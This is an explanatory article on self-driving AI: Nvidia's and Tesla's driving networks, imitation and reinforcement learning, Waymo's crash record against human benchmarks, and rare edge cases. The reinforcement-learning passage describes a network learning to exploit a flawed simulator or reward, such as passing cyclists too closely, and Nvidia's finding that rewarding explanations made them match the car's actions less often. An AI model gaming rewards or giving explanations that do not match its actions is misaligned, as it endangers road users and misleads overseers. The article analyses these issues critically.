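Nvidia trained and tested the model on 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries, plus 700,000 clips with written explanations. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, it left the road in 11%, compared with 17% for a version without explanations. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3% of scenarios, which the paper reports as a 25% reduction, but the difference is about one scenario and well within the margin of error. Leaving the road in 11% of difficult scenarios is far too often for a driverless car, though Nvidia used only two forward-facing cameras and gave the model no route.

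Tesla has described its network mostly in talks, posts and release notes. The company says version 15 of its "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" software, which first reached customers in November 2026, upgrades every part of an end-to-end network. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v15’s ‘Reality View’ has one complaint* (2026) reports that the model that outputs driving actions has 3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The part that processes images also serves Tesla's driverless taxis and its humanoid robot, and Tesla trained it on millions of internet videos. Tesla credits it with a 25-fold improvement in the rate of "critical interventions". *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) notes that the company has defined neither the term nor the baseline, so the number is hard to use. In customers' cars, the software remains driver assistance.

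### Cameras alone, or with lidar and radar

Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo combines them with lidar and radar. The strongest reason to think cameras could be enough is that people drive by sight. Roads, signs and signals are designed to be seen, and an attentive, sober driver has very few serious crashes. Cameras are also cheap enough to put on every car a company sells, and those cars can collect training data. Elluswamy says Tesla's fleet produces the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day. That is about ten times the 447,000 hours that Baniodeh and colleagues used for their whole study, although Tesla trains on only a selected part of its fleet's data. Internet video can also help train a camera system, whereas nobody has a comparable stock of lidar recordings. Using one kind of sensor also means the software doesn't have to resolve conflicts between different kinds.

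Using several kinds of sensor helps because each covers conditions in which another is weak. A camera system has to infer distance from images, while lidar measures it directly and works in the dark. Redundancy also helps, because one sensor may detect what another misses. Suppose cameras missed a cyclist once in 10,000 encounters and lidar once in 1,000. If the misses were unrelated, both would miss the cyclist only once in 10 million encounters. But if 1% of the cameras' misses happened in fog thick enough to make lidar fail as well, both would miss the cyclist at least once in a million. Such common-cause failures, in which one condition makes several components fail at once, limit the benefit of adding sensors.

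Waymo says its 200 million driverless miles show that safe operation at scale needs more than cameras. Those miles show that cars with cameras, lidar and radar can do well, but Waymo has no comparable camera-only fleet to show how much worse cars would do without the other sensors. Tesla's cars have driven many more miles, but a human supervised nearly all of them, so they don't show whether cameras alone are enough either. The answer probably depends on the goal. Cameras may well be enough to beat the average driver. If the goal is almost no deaths, rare sensing failures matter much more, which makes redundant sensors more useful.

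The two companies disagree about maps in a similar way. Waymo gives its cars a detailed stored map, which it treats as another input and finds especially useful in poor visibility.

### Imitation learning and compounding error

The simplest way to train a driving network is imitation learning. Engineers record what human drivers did in each situation and adjust the network until it does the same. If *s* is a situation, *a* is the human's action and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability the network gives to that action, training minimizes:

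*L* = −E[log π(*a* | *s*)], averaged over situations that **human drivers** got into

When a network learns to drive by imitating recorded drivers, its small errors can compound. Suppose the drivers nearly always passed cyclists with four feet to spare. If the network makes a small steering error and the car ends up three feet away, it has few training examples of that situation. It is therefore more likely to make another error, which takes the car into a situation even less like those in the recordings.

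Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how fast this can get worse. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step in situations the human got into, and let *T* be the number of steps. Count the cost of each step as between 0 and 1. The total expected cost *J* of the learned driver then satisfies:

*J*(learned) ≤ *J*(human) + *T*²ε

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple explanation of why errors can grow with the square of the number of steps, *T*. If the system has a chance ε of making an error at each step, the chance that its first error comes at step *t* is ε(1 − ε)^(*t*−1). If it never recovers, all *T* − *t* + 1 steps from that point on go wrong. Multiplying these two quantities and adding up the results for every *t* gives an average of roughly ε*T*²/2 wrong steps, as long as ε*T* is small.

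At ten steps a second and one error every 10,000 steps, a system that always recovered at once would average 0.06 bad steps in a minute, while one that never recovered would average about 18. Over two minutes, the averages would be 0.12 and 69, so doubling the time doubles the first figure and nearly quadruples the second.

This is a worst case, and mistakes in real driving are often easier to recover from. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proved in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the extra cost is at most *uT*ε if the error rate ε is measured in the situations the learned driver gets into, and if one wrong action never adds more than *u* to the cost when an expert takes over afterwards. When a car is a few inches off its line, *u* is small because a person could correct it in a moment, but an expert may be unable to correct a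 car that has already turned into the cyclist's path. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no algorithm can escape the squared growth in general without further assumptions like these, even if it can ask the expert questions.

Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy, DAgger. The learned system drives, an expert gives the correct action for each situation it reached, and engineers add those answers to the training data, retrain the system and repeat. DAgger worked well in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros. A half-trained car can't safely explore city traffic, but Waymo does something similar with its working fleet. Its software flags poor driving from real trips, Waymo generates a better alternative for each case, and the driving model trains on those alternatives.

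### Closed-loop training and reinforcement learning

In closed-loop training, the car's actions change what happens next. Waymo compares the alternative, replaying a recording, to stepping into a video, where the surrounding traffic moves but does not react to the car. In a closed-loop simulator, a car that drifts towards a cyclist stays off course until the software corrects it, and a driver behind may brake in response. Training therefore includes the situations that the software's own mistakes create.

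Reinforcement learning uses that practice. Engineers define a reward *r* for each step, such as a small amount for progress and a large penalty for a collision, and adjust the network to maximize the expected total:

*J* = E[*r*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + *r*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + … + *r*(*s*_T, *a*_T)], averaged over drives by **the network itself**

Training with a reward differs from imitation in the situations it averages over and in how it measures success. A system that copied people perfectly would also copy their speeding. A reward can penalize speeding even if every driver in the data did it.

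Nvidia's version works on groups of plans. Alpamayo-R1 produces several plans for one scene, and each gets a reward *r*ᵢ. Its advantage *A*ᵢ is that reward minus the group's average. Training then maximizes:

E[*w*ᵢ × (log π(plan *i*) − λ × KL)], where *w*ᵢ = exp(β*A*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β*A*ⱼ)

Plans with above-average rewards get larger weights *w*ᵢ, so the network becomes more likely to produce them. The KL term measures how far the network has moved from its imitation-trained version, and λ sets the penalty for moving. Nvidia tested the effect of adding rewards one at a time:

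| Training of Alpamayo-R1 | Average distance from human's path | Quality of explanation (0 to 5) | Explanation matches action (0 to 1) | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for good explanations | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Plus reward for matching the action | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Plus reward for safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

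When Nvidia trained its driving model with rewards only for good explanations, the explanations improved but matched the car's actions less often. A sensible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the car will act sensibly, unless the model has been trained to act consistently with its explanations. The safety reward cut close encounters by about 40% compared with the training setup listed just above it in Nvidia's results table.

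This training only partly solves the problem of compounding error. Each plan starts from a recorded scene and lasts about six seconds, so the training doesn't cover recovery from drift that builds up over a minute. Waymo's training addresses more of the problem because the car keeps driving in a simulator, where its earlier actions affect the situations it faces later.

A weakness of reinforcement learning is that the network learns whatever earns reward in the simulator, even if the simulator or the reward is flawed. If simulated cyclists never swung out, passing close to them would save time without penalty, and the network could learn to do it. Waymo uses a separate "Critic" to judge the driving, and says that without one the driver would risk "grading its own homework". But Waymo builds the driver, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model. If that model were badly wrong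 about how cyclists behave near vans, all three might be wrong in the same way, so real driving and outside tests are still necessary.

### What more data and computing power improve

Language models improve predictably as developers increase data and computing power. Baniodeh and colleagues tested whether forecasting and planning for driving do too. They used 5.6 million miles driven by Waymo's human safety drivers, with no autonomous miles, and trained 84 models of between 900,000 and 118 million parameters on seven different computing budgets. For each budget they found the model size with the lowest error, and then fitted a curve:

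*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *L*∞

Here *C* is the computing used for training and *L* is the average forecasting error. The exponent *b* is negative, so the error falls as *C* grows, but never below the floor *L*∞. The best model size grew as *C*^0.63 and the best number of training examples as *C*^0.44. With ten times the computing, the best model would therefore be about 4.3 times larger and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best driving models were also about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing, which helps because software in a car has to react quickly.

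The prediction error may have a floor because people are partly unpredictable, in which case no amount of computing would remove it. The researchers think the floor more likely comes from their limited dataset, overlapping examples and the simple scene descriptions they gave the models.

Baniodeh and colleagues also let the models drive in simulation, where those trained with more computation failed less often. Earlier studies had often found that models with better forecasts did not drive better. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest this was because those studies compared models that differed in many ways, while their own models differed only in scale. The result is encouraging, though they caution that they tested too narrow a range of computation to establish a precise law relating it to driving performance.

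These results don't show that larger models make fewer fatal errors. A simulated drive counted as a failure if the car crashed, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver had, so the number of failures could fall just because fewer cars drove too slowly. The data also contain almost nothing about deaths. At the American average of one death per 91 million miles, the expected number of deaths in 5.6 million miles is 0.06.

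Rare events also barely affect the average error, which is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to what happened. Suppose the cyclist swings out, and one model had given this a 1 in 50 chance while another had given it 1 in 1,000. Their errors are 3.9 and 6.9, a difference that could decide whether the car slows down in time. But if such a moment came once in a million forecasts, it would change the average by only 0.000003. The second model could easily have the lower average error if it were very slightly better at predicting cars that drive straight ahead.

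In Nvidia's results, adding the safety reward cut close encounters from 6.2% to 3.7% but slightly increased the average distance from the human's path.

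## What the crash record of driverless cars shows

Close encounters in a simulator are indirect evidence of safety. Driverless cars have now driven enough real miles that we can compare their crashes with those of human drivers, although most of the public evidence is about Waymo.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million "rider-only" miles by the end of June 2026, meaning miles with no human driver in the car and often no rider either. About 92 million were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from the percentages and differences that the company publishes.

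| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

Waymo announced these results in September 2026, and they were still its newest in late November. In June, Waymo (2026) had reported almost the same percentages for 220 million miles.

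The 95% figure depends on only three crashes, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. It may be slightly too high, because Waymo needs a police report to class a crash as serious and lists the case as "unknown" until it gets one. Two more serious crashes would lower the reduction to 91%. The 82% figure for injuries is more reliable because it comes from 183 crashes. Waymo's cars had an injury crash about every 1.5 million miles, compared with one every 265,000 miles for the human benchmark.

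### How Waymo calculates the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash records and traffic mileage for the counties where it operates. It keeps only the data for passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, and leaves out freeways.

It then corrects the human benchmark for unreported crashes. Waymo has to tell NHTSA about every crash with an alleged injury, but NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes. The correction therefore raises the injury benchmark by 47% (100/68 = 1.47). Without it, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so those two comparisons probably understate its reductions slightly.

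The benchmark also depends on where in a city people drive. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. A taxi fleet that does four-fifths of its driving downtown should be compared with 5.2, the rate human drivers would have if they divided their miles the same way. Waymo makes this adjustment by splitting each city into small cells and weighting the human crash rate in each cell by the miles its taxis drive there.

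Finally, Waymo counts crashed vehicles per mile, not crashes per mile. Suppose two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, or half a crash per 100 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. If a driverless car travels 100 miles and collides with a human-driven car from outside its fleet, the fleet has had one crash in 100 miles. Comparing that with the half a crash per 100 miles would make the driverless car seem twice as dangerous as a human driver, although it crashed just as often. The mistake is easy to make with published totals. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

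Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police databases also omit vehicles that made no contact. This keeps the two sets of data comparable, but it excludes any crash that a driverless car causes without contact.

### Which kinds of crash have fallen most

Waymo's injury crashes have fallen by very different amounts depending on the type of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
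|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The reductions in crashes are smallest where the driverless car has the least control. Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions* describes a Phoenix crash in which a car ran a red light and hit the SUV in front of a Waymo. The car and the SUV both spun, and the Waymo was hit too. Improving the Waymo's software could hardly have prevented the first impact.

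Front-to-rear crashes make up 17% of injury crashes in the human benchmark but nearly half of Waymo's. In a two-car crash of this kind, one car hits the other, so average drivers hit and are hit equally often. A car that never ran into anyone, but that other drivers hit at the usual rate, would have 50% fewer front-to-rear crashes than an average driver, which is close to Waymo's 48% reduction.

The same reasoning makes the result at junctions more impressive. If human drivers start half of the junction crashes they are in, a car that started none but avoided none of the others would have 50% fewer. To reach 96%, it would also have to avoid injury in about 92% of the crashes that others start. That is better than Waymo's software did as responder in the Chandler replays, where it avoided 73% of collisions between motor vehicles. The measures differ, though, because a collision that hurts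 nobody counts as a failure in the Chandler figure but not in the junction figure.

Responsibility for a rear-end crash is not always clear. In August 2026, a driver in Denver ran into a stopped car and pushed it into the back of an empty Waymo. According to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, both drivers said the Waymo had stopped suddenly for no apparent reason. Waymo said it had stopped for a pedestrian waiting to cross, but one driver said they had seen nobody crossing. Police cited the rear driver for following too closely.

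*Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), found that other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they ran into the back of human-driven cars. There were only 13 of these crashes, so there may be no real difference. The study found no sign that Waymo's cars were hit from behind more often, as they presumably would be if they often braked without good reason. Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human-driven cars did, with two crashes.

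Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found a similar imbalance without using mileage, so the study could include every operator that reports to NHTSA. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one.

Some injuries have nothing to do with how the car drives, so automating the driving does not prevent them. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* examined 45 serious crashes and found three in which a passenger had opened a door into someone's path. Warning the passenger or briefly keeping the door locked might prevent such crashes.

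### The IIHS study and the San Francisco benchmark

Waymo makes the two crash counts comparable by raising the human count to allow for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues instead reduced the driverless count. They collected the reports companies filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024 and merged duplicates, which cut 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They then removed incidents that happened off public roads, had a person driving, or weren't really crashes, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park.

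That left 736 crashes with usable descriptions. The researchers read each one and, disregarding the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side, judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 159, or 22%. Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars driving without a human.

Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 75%. For injury crashes, the reduction was 81%. Results varied widely between cities, with 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 3% more in Austin. The Austin result means little because Waymo had only two such crashes there, in 555,000 miles.

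The San Francisco results matter more. Waymo claims a 90% reduction in injury crashes there, its best such result in any city. This is higher than the 35% figure partly because the 35% covers all police-reportable crashes. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS data show a 76% reduction. Most of the remaining gap comes from different estimates of how often human drivers crash. The table shows how many human-driven vehicles were in injury crashes per million miles.

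| City | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's benchmark without the reporting correction | IIHS's human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.44 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.28 |

Waymo's and IIHS's estimates of the human crash rate nearly agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles once the correction for unreported crashes is removed. In San Francisco, Waymo's estimate is more than three times as high as IIHS's. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other nearby places, while Waymo gives most weight to the streets where its cars drive most. Waymo's method is better in principle, since human drivers crash more often on crowded streets. But San Francisco accounts for more than half of the expected human crashes in Waymo's total, so the national result depends heavily on weighting that city's streets correctly.

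A rough test is to replace Waymo's San Francisco benchmark with the IIHS rate, after raising it for unreported crashes. This lowers the reduction in injury crashes there from 90% to 64%, close to Waymo's result for Los Angeles, and the reduction across all five areas from 82% to 71%. These lower figures are probably too pessimistic, because they compare dense city driving with a region full of quieter roads. The official mileage for San Francisco also changed sharply in 2024, and Teoh and colleagues suspect an error.

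### Insurance claims and responsibility

Police and company reports count the crashes a car was involved in, regardless of who was at fault. Insurance claims come closer to measuring responsibility, because a third-party liability claim is a request for a driver's insurer to pay for harm to someone else. The reinsurance company Swiss Re has worked with Waymo on two studies of these claims. Over the first 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no bodily-injury claims.

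The later study covered 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo cars in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for the general driving population. The reductions were still 86% and 90% compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which are more likely to have features such as automatic braking. The newness of Waymo's cars therefore explains little of the difference.

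Claims should fall further than crashes if other drivers cause most of the crashes that remain. People who collide with a car covered in cameras may also be less willing to dispute the blame, which would lower claims regardless of how well the car drives. The studies cover less than a tenth of the distance Waymo's cars have now driven.

### Objections to the comparison

Quartz reported that critics want more independent evaluation because much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. Waymo answers that federal rules require it to report crashes, that it publishes the identifier of every case it counts, and that journals have reviewed its methods. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan, said in Waymo's June announcement that the consistency across cities supports the conclusions. The IIHS study is stronger support because Waymo didn't write it.

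Even so, IIHS had to use mileage that Waymo supplied and crash descriptions that the operators wrote. Jang's study used a language model to determine from such descriptions which vehicle had run into the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that it was the automated car, but the model identified the automated car in only seven of them. Operators' accounts can apparently make their own cars look more passive than they were. This is less of a problem for the airbag and injury counts, which come from separate fields in the reports.

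Another objection is that an empty car has nobody inside to hurt, and about half of the Waymo cars in IIHS's data on driverless crashes were empty. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes in which an airbag deployed have fallen by 82%, the same as injury crashes.

That is a good reply, but empty cars still account for part of the injury result. In Jang's sample of more severe crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of all driverless crashes, 44% of those with people in the driverless car, and 66% of human drivers' crashes. Multiplying Waymo's injury crashes by 44/28 to correct for empty cars would cut the 82% reduction to about 72%. Adding the pessimistic San Francisco assumption would lower it to about 54%. Both adjustments are crude, but a large reduction remains after them.

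Exposing fewer people to crashes is also a benefit, unless empty trips add a lot of traffic. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, driverless taxis would have to drive more than five times the miles they replaced before they caused more injury crashes overall. Waymo's own answer, that total driving would have to rise by more than 80%, understates its case.

The benchmark includes drunk, sleepy and distracted drivers, so beating it does not mean beating a good driver. Waymo argues that today's actual drivers are the right comparison for whether its cars reduce harm, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Excluding drunk and sleepy drivers would probably change the injury comparison only modestly. In the crash survey that IIHS analysed in 2020, incapacitation alone accounted for 10% of crashes, and removing a tenth of the benchmark crashes would lower Waymo's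 reduction from 82% to 80%. Distraction is much more common, so an attentive driver would be a harder standard to beat. Alcohol also plays a larger role in deaths than in crashes generally.

The lack of data on snow and freeways limits where the result applies, but it doesn't make the comparison unfair, because Waymo's five areas get little snow and its human benchmark excludes freeways. Teoh and colleagues found that 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the areas they studied were on interstates and freeways, a large part of the problem that these figures don't cover. Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison, and its failures on freeways and around school buses barely affect the injury totals.

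### Tesla, Zoox, Cruise and the Chinese fleets

Waymo was the only operator in the IIHS study that published the mileage needed to calculate a driverless crash rate. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes but don't have to report how far they drive or whether a human was driving. The researchers counted 50 police-reportable crashes from 2021 to 2024 for Cruise, which General Motors owned, and 10 for Zoox, which Amazon owns. Some of these happened with a human supervising. Without mileage, these counts don't show whether either company's safety record is good or bad.

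The mix of crash types is a poor substitute for crash rates. Collisions in which one vehicle hit the side of another made up 29% of Cruise's driverless crashes and 17% of Waymo's. This could mean that Cruise's cars were worse at junctions, or only that they had fewer crashes of other kinds. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

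Tesla's claim that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries is hard to interpret for the same reason. By Waymo's benchmark for Austin, human drivers have an injury crash about every 308,000 miles. A clean record over that distance without a human on board would be unremarkable, but it would be extraordinary over 30 million miles, in which human drivers would have nearly 100 injury crashes.

NHTSA's reporting order applies to American roads, so it does not cover driving in China by Baidu, Pony.ai and other Chinese companies. Judging the crash rate of those fleets would require their driverless mileage, a full list of crashes and a benchmark for the Chinese cities where they operate. Waymo's benchmark would not be suitable because traffic, roads and reporting rules differ there.

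### Deaths in crashes involving driverless cars

Westword counted three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars by late August 2026. In each case, the Waymo car was empty and was not considered at fault.

- San Francisco, January 2025: A Waymo had stopped at a red light with another car behind it, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. A human driver then crashed into the stationary traffic from behind. NBC Bay Area described it as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car.
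- Tempe, Arizona, September 2025: A Waymo was slowing to turn into a car park and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit its rear left corner, according to the company's account in *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The rider fell into the road. Another car hit the rider less than a second later and drove away, as Boing Boing's *waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in tempe arizona* (2025) reported.
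- Dallas, August 2026: A human driver hit a man who was crossing the road, and the impact threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. This is the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

Westword's count covers only Waymo, stops in August, and excludes deaths in which a human was supposed to be supervising. An Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018. In October 2026, a Tesla hit and killed a 71-year-old pedestrian on a freeway in Vallejo, California, reportedly while its "Full Self-Driving" driver assistance was on (Barmann, 2026, *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo*).

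Waymo publishes no separate fatality rate because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. In the IIHS study, human drivers were in fatal crashes at a rate of one vehicle per 45 million miles, or about six in 271 million. Waymo's cars were in two over that distance, not counting the Dallas crash, which came later. If Waymo's true rate were the same as the human rate, two or fewer would occur about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

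For now, Waymo includes deaths in "serious injury or worse". The fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe are probably two of the three in that category. Leaving deaths out would be misleading, because a car would look safer if its crashes killed people instead of seriously injuring them.

A fatality rate that counts every death in a crash involving a Waymo car would also be a poor measure of fatal software errors at this stage. In both crashes, a person crashed into stopped or slowing traffic. No death in Westword's count is known to have resulted from a mistake by Waymo's software, but a flaw that killed one person every billion miles on average would have about a three-in-four chance of not having killed anyone yet.

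## The long tail of rare driving situations

If Waymo's software has a flaw that kills once in a billion miles, it probably shows up only in situations the cars rarely encounter. Each such situation would add little to the death toll, but there may be an enormous number of them, and engineers can't train or test a car on situations they have neither recorded nor imagined.

### Rare events, edge cases and unknown unknowns

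An event that is rare per mile can still happen often to a large fleet. Something that happens to a person once in 600,000 miles, roughly a lifetime of driving, would happen nearly every day to a fleet of 4,000 taxis that each covered 50,000 miles a year.

An edge case is a situation that a system's design or training has not prepared it for. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) also required the situation to be rare. Koopman's later *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* drops that condition and counts anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road. The same situation can therefore be an edge case for one company's system but not for another's. Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included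 neither rain nor construction zones.

A corner case combines conditions that are each normal, such as an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. It is also an edge case if the combination causes a problem that none of the conditions causes alone.

The long tail is the set of driving situations that are each rare but together come up regularly. Mathematically, it is described by a heavy-tailed distribution, in which probabilities shrink slowly from the common to the rare. Suppose there are a million kinds of situation, and the second most common occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. The top 1,000 kinds then account for only 52% of encounters. If each kind were instead half as common as the one before it, the top 20 would account for all but one encounter in a million.

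Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it encounters in use. It can occur in ordinary driving. For example, a car trained only in Phoenix would encounter it at every junction in London.

An unknown unknown is a danger that nobody on the project has thought of. The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but meets unexpected conditions. It sorts scenarios into four groups by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and the driverless-truck company Kodiak uses this scheme. *Coverage Driven Metrics* (2020) describes a test car taken to Australia, whose software judged an animal's distance by assuming that its feet were on the ground. That assumption failed for kangaroos, which leave the ground when they hop.

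| Situation | Term that fits best | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| A mattress on the road | Rare event, from a long tail of possible debris | The car must decide whether to stop, steer round or drive over an object it may never have seen |
| A child behind a parked van | Corner case | Children, vans and streets are all familiar, but the sensors can't see through the van |
| A police officer overriding a green light | Edge case, if the training data contain few such officers | Two familiar signals conflict, and the usual rule about green lights no longer applies |
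| Snow in a city that never has it | Distribution shift | Images and stopping distances change for every car in the city on the same morning |

All four situations are foreseeable. More training data would help most with the mattress and the police officer. A lower speed is the remedy in the child's case, and a company can keep its cars parked until the snow melts.

### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

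Koopman's argument concerns how little engineers may gain by fixing problems one at a time. Imagine a million kinds of situation that a car can't handle, each of which it meets once per billion miles on average. It therefore meets one of them every 1,000 miles. If the encounters are independent, the share of kinds it has met after *m* miles is:

1 − e^(−*m* / 1,000,000,000)

After 100 million miles, the kinds already encountered account for only 9.5% of rare situations, so the next one has about a 90% chance of being a new kind. That chance would be far lower if only 100 kinds produced the same total frequency.

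| | 100 kinds | A million kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between encounters with any of them | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Miles between encounters with one particular kind | 100,000 | 1 billion |
| Share of kinds met after 100 million miles | 100% | 9.5% |
| Miles between problems once engineers have fixed every kind met | No problems left | 1,105 |

Both cars start with the same failure rate, so the rate alone can't tell engineers which of the two they have.

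In his NASA workshop slides *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) imagined a car that had an unsafe "surprise" every million miles and was tested for a billion miles. If there were 100 kinds of surprise, the developers would see each about ten times and could fix them all. If there were 100,000, they would see 1% of them, and fixing those would lengthen the average gap between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

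A real tail would contain both common and very rare kinds of situation, which can make early progress misleading. Suppose half of the encounters in the first example came from 100 kinds and half from a million. Fixing everything met in the first 10 million miles would roughly double the distance between problems, from 1,000 miles to 2,010. Another 90 million miles of driving and fixing would raise it only to 2,103. Koopman calls this a ceiling in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), and warns that it could prevent a simple routine of driving, failing and fixing from reaching acceptable safety. A car would also need to recognise that it had met something new.

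*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) points out that *n* independent yes-or-no features, such as whether there is oncoming traffic, define 2ⁿ classes of scenario. Twenty features are enough for more than a million. Some combinations can't occur, and most don't affect what the car should do, but a few do. Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on a pole that carries a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop and then go when the way is clear. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign round to "slow".

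### Estimating what is still unseen

Nobody can look up how many kinds of situation exist, but repeats in the data give a clue. With 100 equally common kinds, a car would typically meet its first repeat after about a dozen encounters. With a million, it would take more than a thousand. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good developed with Alan Turing and published in 1953, uses this clue:

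chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

Here *n* is the total number of observations and *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. To see why the formula works, suppose we remove one observation at random. It would be new, given all the others, if its kind appears nowhere else, which is true of exactly *f*₁ of the *n* observations.

In the example with a million kinds, 100 million miles produce 100,000 encounters, and about 90,500 kinds turn up exactly once. The estimate is therefore 90.5%, which is correct, and calculating it doesn't require knowing how many kinds there are. With 100 kinds, none would turn up exactly once, so the estimate would be zero.

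*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the expected squared error is at most about 0.62/*n*. With 100,000 observations, the typical error is at most a quarter of a percentage point, which is easily small enough to tell the two tails apart. But the smallest estimate above zero is 1/*n*, so the method can't measure a one-in-a-million chance from 100,000 observations.

Deciding what counts as a "kind" is harder. If every mattress is its own kind, nearly everything is new, and if all debris is one kind, hardly anything is. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, show how much this matters. They used a neural network to sort about 14,000 three-second scenes from German motorways, first into 64 kinds and then into 253. They then calculated how many scenes a dataset would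 need to have a 95% chance of containing every kind, plus an imaginary extra one with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The answer was about 3,900 scenes with 64 kinds and 35,800 with 253, so the same recordings were either more than sufficient or less than half of what was necessary. (Both numbers are approximate, because the researchers ran far fewer simulations than their own precision target required.)

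Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found a similar effect in data from wearable motion sensors. They also point out that one example may be too few to learn from, so their measure includes every kind with fewer than a chosen number of examples. If that number were five, the car with a million kinds of situation would probably not have enough examples of any of them after 100 million miles.

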